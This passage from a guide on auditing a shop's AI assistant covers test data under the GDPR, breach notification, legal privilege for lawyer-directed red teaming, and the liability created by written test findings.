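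Using invented customers in tests avoids most of the conflict with data protection. Microsoft bars suppliers from using its personal data in development and test environments unless there is no alternative, in which case they must anonymise it. Replacing each name with a code isn't enough if someone can still work out who the person is.

Evidence from normal operation is harder to handle because the shop's query log contains real customers' data. An auditor can often check the log on the shop's premises, with names hidden and without taking a copy. But redaction can remove the field that shows whose order a query returned. It's better to replace each customer's identity with a consistent code and let the auditor check a few codes against the originals.

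Sometimes a test reveals that a leak has already happened. Suppose the testers find the SQL flaw, search the live log for similar queries and discover that a real customer received a stranger's order in August. Jannawar distinguishes security failures, which need a repair, from privacy failures, which may also need a legal review and notification. Under the GDPR, the shop would normally have 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Before they start, testers therefore need to know whom to call if they find a leak.

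### Legal privilege

Some companies hesitate to write down what their testers find, because a customer's lawyer could use the report to prove that the company knew about a flaw. In the United States, attorney-client privilege offers some protection for confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to obtain or give legal advice. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, think it would probably cover red teaming that a lawyer directs in order to advise on compliance, although no court had ruled directly on the question when they wrote.

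Most courts look at the main purpose of a communication, so copying a lawyer into routine test emails doesn't make them privileged. Eichen and colleagues cite the retailer Target, which ran two investigations after a data breach, one for business reasons and one under outside lawyers. The court treated the lawyers' investigation as privileged because Target had kept the two apart. Eichen and colleagues recommend the same separation for AI tests, with different teams, a different outside firm for the legal work, and a contract stating that its purpose is legal advice.

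This is hard to reconcile with an audit. Showing privileged material to an outsider can end the protection, and disclosing a summary can expose the full findings. Eichen and colleagues say the safest course is to disclose nothing, or as little as possible and only in general terms, but an auditor needs the details. The shop should therefore treat its evidence file as a business record that outsiders will read, and keep any lawyer-led testing separate. It also can't show the auditor only the favourable half of a privileged report. That would be misleading audit evidence, and Eichen and colleagues say such selective disclosure makes a court more likely to order the release of the rest.

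Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts either. An opposing lawyer can still question the shop's engineers under oath about whether the assistant could read other customers' orders, even if the engineers learned this only from a privileged report.

### Do written findings create liability?

The fear has some basis, because the shop's file proves that it knew about 31 policy breaches in October and, with Okafor's signature, that it chose to keep running an assistant that still gave repair advice. If a customer follows the advice about the thermal cut-out and has a fire, the customer's lawyer could use the signed acceptance as evidence against the shop.

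But Eichen and colleagues think companies are most exposed when they have tested and can't show that they responded properly. So the shop's best defence is its records of the fix and the retest. Avoiding tests wouldn't remove the flaw, and a customer whose order leaked could reasonably ask why the shop ran model-written SQL without checking it. Where the GDPR requires the shop to test its security measures regularly, it would also have trouble showing that it had complied.

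These replies don't help a company that records a critical finding and leaves it open for a year. That company may well be worse off than one that never looked, at least in court. The remedy is to give every serious finding an owner and a deadline the shop can meet, and to switch off the affected feature if the deadline passes without a fix. The shop could stop drawing charts for a month without losing many customers.

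Testers should record what happened, such as "the query returned one order belonging to another test customer", and leave it to lawyers to decide whether that would break a law. They should give the reason for each severity rating and not guess who was careless. If the shop shares the file with an auditor, a confidentiality agreement can limit what the auditor copies or passes on, but it won't make an ordinary business record privileged.
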